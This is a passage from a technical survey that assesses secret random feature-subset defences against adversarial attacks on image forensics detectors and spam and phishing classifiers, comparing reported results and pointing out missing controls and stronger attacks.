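*Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to neural networks. The convolutional layers of a trained network turn each image into 1,728 or 3,200 numbers, depending on the network. A new classifier is trained on some of these numbers, selected using a secret key. The attacker, unaware of the change, attacks the original network and succeeds against it at least 98% of the time.

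They also trained a new classifier on all the numbers, with the same structure as the original network's final layers but using less of the training data. This control shows how much protection comes from retraining alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with all the numbers and then with 30 random ones, averaged over 50 subsets. PGD is projected gradient descent, I-FGSM is a similar method that stops once the network misclassifies the input, and L-BFGS searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

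| Network and task | No attack | PGD | I-FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayarNet2016, resizing | 98.0 → 97.0 | 31.5 → 58.5 | 0.6 → 43.4 | 20.3 → 48.8 |
| BayarNet2016, median filtering | 99.0 → 96.8 | 81.9 → 79.7 | 4.3 → 30.8 | 39.7 → 56.1 |
| BayarNet2016, contrast | 80.5 → 80.1 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 93.9 → 90.7 | 35.1 → 64.7 |
| BarniNet2018, resizing | 100 → 92.7 | 89.8 → 81.8 | 75.2 → 65.5 | 81.2 → 70.7 |
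| BarniNet2018, median filtering | 99.7 → 99.4 | 85.2 → 88.5 | 13.7 → 30.0 | 71.3 → 79.6 |
| BarniNet2018, contrast | 98.2 → 94.3 | 33.5 → 56.7 | 34.0 → 76.3 | 26.2 → 39.8 |

In eight of the 18 attack tests, retraining alone brought accuracy above 70%. In those eight, adding the secret subset made little difference or lowered accuracy, with changes between −10.5 and +8.3 points. In the other ten tests, it added 14 to 43 points. Without the retraining control, the whole gain in all 18 tests would have seemed to come from the subset.

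Two results in the table warrant caution. BayarNet2016's contrast detector is more accurate under some attacks than without one, because the attack tests contain only processed images. The detector apparently labels many originals as processed too, but these tests don't measure that error. The gain from 34.0% to 76.3% in the last row is doubtful because the 34.0% for the full set of 3,200 numbers may be a mistake. Accuracy in the same test was 83.6% with 400 of the numbers, and it fell steadily as the subset shrank.

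Barni and colleagues also replaced the final layers with an SVM. They expected this to hinder the attacks further, but the results were mixed. With all the features in use, the SVM was more accurate than the retrained layers in nine of the 18 tests and less accurate in eight. For BayarNet2016's median-filtering detector, the SVM reduced accuracy under PGD from 81.9% to 29.6%. Using a secret subset of 30 features helped the SVM where it was weak. Under L-BFGS, the subset raised the accuracy of BayarNet2016's three detectors from 39.4%, 5.0% and 38.6% to 69.6%, 50.7% and 70.5%.

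In *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022), Nowroozi, Mohammadi and colleagues applied the same combination of an SVM and a random feature subset to network traffic, and report that it resists transfer by over 60%. Because their defence introduces both at once, that figure does not show how much of the resistance comes from keeping the subset secret.

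### Stronger transfer attacks

Retraining probably works so well because the attacks are designed to find small perturbations, which move an image only just across the original network's decision boundary. A slightly different boundary is then enough to undo the attack.

Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*, had found signs of this without any feature selection. They attacked a median-filtering detector and tested the altered images on a network of the same design trained on other photographs. A faint attack transferred in 4% of cases, and one with larger steps in 85%. But for resizing detectors, the stronger attack transferred 69% of the time in one direction between networks trained on the two sets of photographs, and almost never in the other.

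In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) continued each attack until the first network was wrong by a chosen margin. Success against a different architecture rose from 0–27% to 84–97% for median filtering, with typical pixel changes still below three grey levels. For resizing, it rose from 0–2% to 52–84%, but required changes of about eight grey levels.

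Changing the architecture therefore gives little lasting protection against a determined attacker. Li and colleagues did not test secret subsets, which might hold up better if the perturbation points in the wrong direction rather than just being too small. Barni and colleagues leave stronger attacks, and attacks on the average over subsets, to future work. Until someone tests these attacks on deep features, the gains of 14 to 43 points apply only to weak attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Similarly, ME-Net's high accuracy under transfer attacks was a poor guide to its accuracy under direct attacks.

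### A spam filter that alternates between subsets

In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) compressed the word counts of 2,000 emails into 20 features. One spam filter used all 20, and the other switched at random between two classifiers that each used ten random features. This older experiment does not test secrecy, although it looks like evidence for it.

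| Filter | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two alternating subsets | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Colbaugh and colleagues computed a separate attack for each filter, so the attack on the alternating filter took both subsets into account. The attacker's only unknown was which classifier would handle a given message. The 20.7-point advantage therefore cannot come from hiding the subsets.

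The attack was also limited. It added the same shift to the features of every message, whereas a spammer could tailor the change to each one. It targeted the alternating pair as a whole, and Dbouk and Shanbhag later showed that attacking the average of the members can make a system that picks one at random look much more robust than it is. Colbaugh and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

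### What repeated queries reveal

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the detector, but many deployed systems answer anyone who submits an input. A fixed subset of pixels would not stay secret for long in such a system. The attacker could take an image near the decision boundary and switch one pixel at a time between black and white. If the label changes, the detector must be using that pixel. A few thousand queries would cover all 784 pixels of an MNIST image several times.

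An attacker may not need to know which features each model uses. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, attacked ensembles of 50 SVMs, each with a random half of the features, on five small datasets that included phishing websites and handwritten digits. Their attacker sees only whether the system accepts an input, and uses the accepted inputs to generate more. The ensembles accepted between 93% and almost 100% of the generated inputs, about the same share as a single SVM. However, this task is easier than finding a small perturbation, because the attacker can use any input that the system accepts and does not have to stay close to a given one.

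Sethi and colleagues then made the system's answers random. If 80% of the members voted to accept an input, the system accepted it with probability 0.8. This reduced the attack's success by 22.9% on average. The attacker responded by submitting each probe five times and keeping only those accepted every time. An input with half the votes passes that test 3% of the time, and one with 95% of the votes passes 77% of the time, so the attacker mostly keeps inputs that a large majority of members accept. This raised the attack's success by 16.7%, to within about 5% of its level without random answers.

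Leaving half of the features out of the deployed model did not stop the attacks either, and 99% still succeeded. But when Sethi and colleagues tested the same attacks on a second model, trained only on the unused features, 32% to 67% succeeded. Querying the deployed model cannot reveal how to imitate features it does not use. A defender can therefore hold those features in reserve to detect attacks and train a replacement. Holding them back lowers accuracy by less than five points.

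In RESSAP, a 2026 system by Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues, about a third of the ensemble's members, chosen at random, answer each query. Each member uses the features that rank highest by importance (how much accuracy drops when a feature's values are shuffled), by stability under noise, or by the sum of the two scores. The tests used 600 artificial examples with ten features each.

| System | Accuracy, no attack | Attack success |
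|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| RESSAP, no random choice of members | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| RESSAP, no feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Picking members at random reduced the attack's success by only three points, while the feature selection reduced it by 19. The random choice had more effect on the number of queries the attacker needed. RESSAP took more queries to fool than the SVM in 78% of cases, compared with 66% when members were not chosen at random. But the attack relied on binary search, which one misleading answer can send in the wrong direction. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues also did not let the attacker repeat queries, a tactic that largely defeated random answers in Sethi and colleagues' tests.

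RESSAP's subsets also overlap by design. Every member built from a given ranking uses that ranking's top feature, and half the members come from the combined ranking. Changing the combined ranking's top feature therefore affects at least half the ensemble.

### When the attacker learns the subset

Defences that transform images with a secret key face the same risks. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) considers attackers who guess the key, average an attack over 30 keys, or train a substitute model with their own key. It reports that the defence remained robust. However, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) notes that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence, even though the key is assumed to stay secret in such systems.

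If the subset leaks, the attacker can attack the reduced detector directly. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Barni and colleagues measured how well this works, so their experiments provide no evidence of white-box robustness. For independent, equally informative features, Chen and colleagues' model predicts that the distance from the average processed image to the decision boundary is proportional to the square root of the number of features in use. A detector with a tenth of the features is therefore about 3.2 times easier to fool under an L2 limit than the full detector if the attacker knows the subset.

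Keeping the subset secret removes this disadvantage, because an attacker who has to perturb all the features needs the full distance again. Under an L∞ limit on the features, however, the attacker can perturb every feature at full strength, so in this model secrecy helps only when correlations between the features make the harmful directions differ between subsets.
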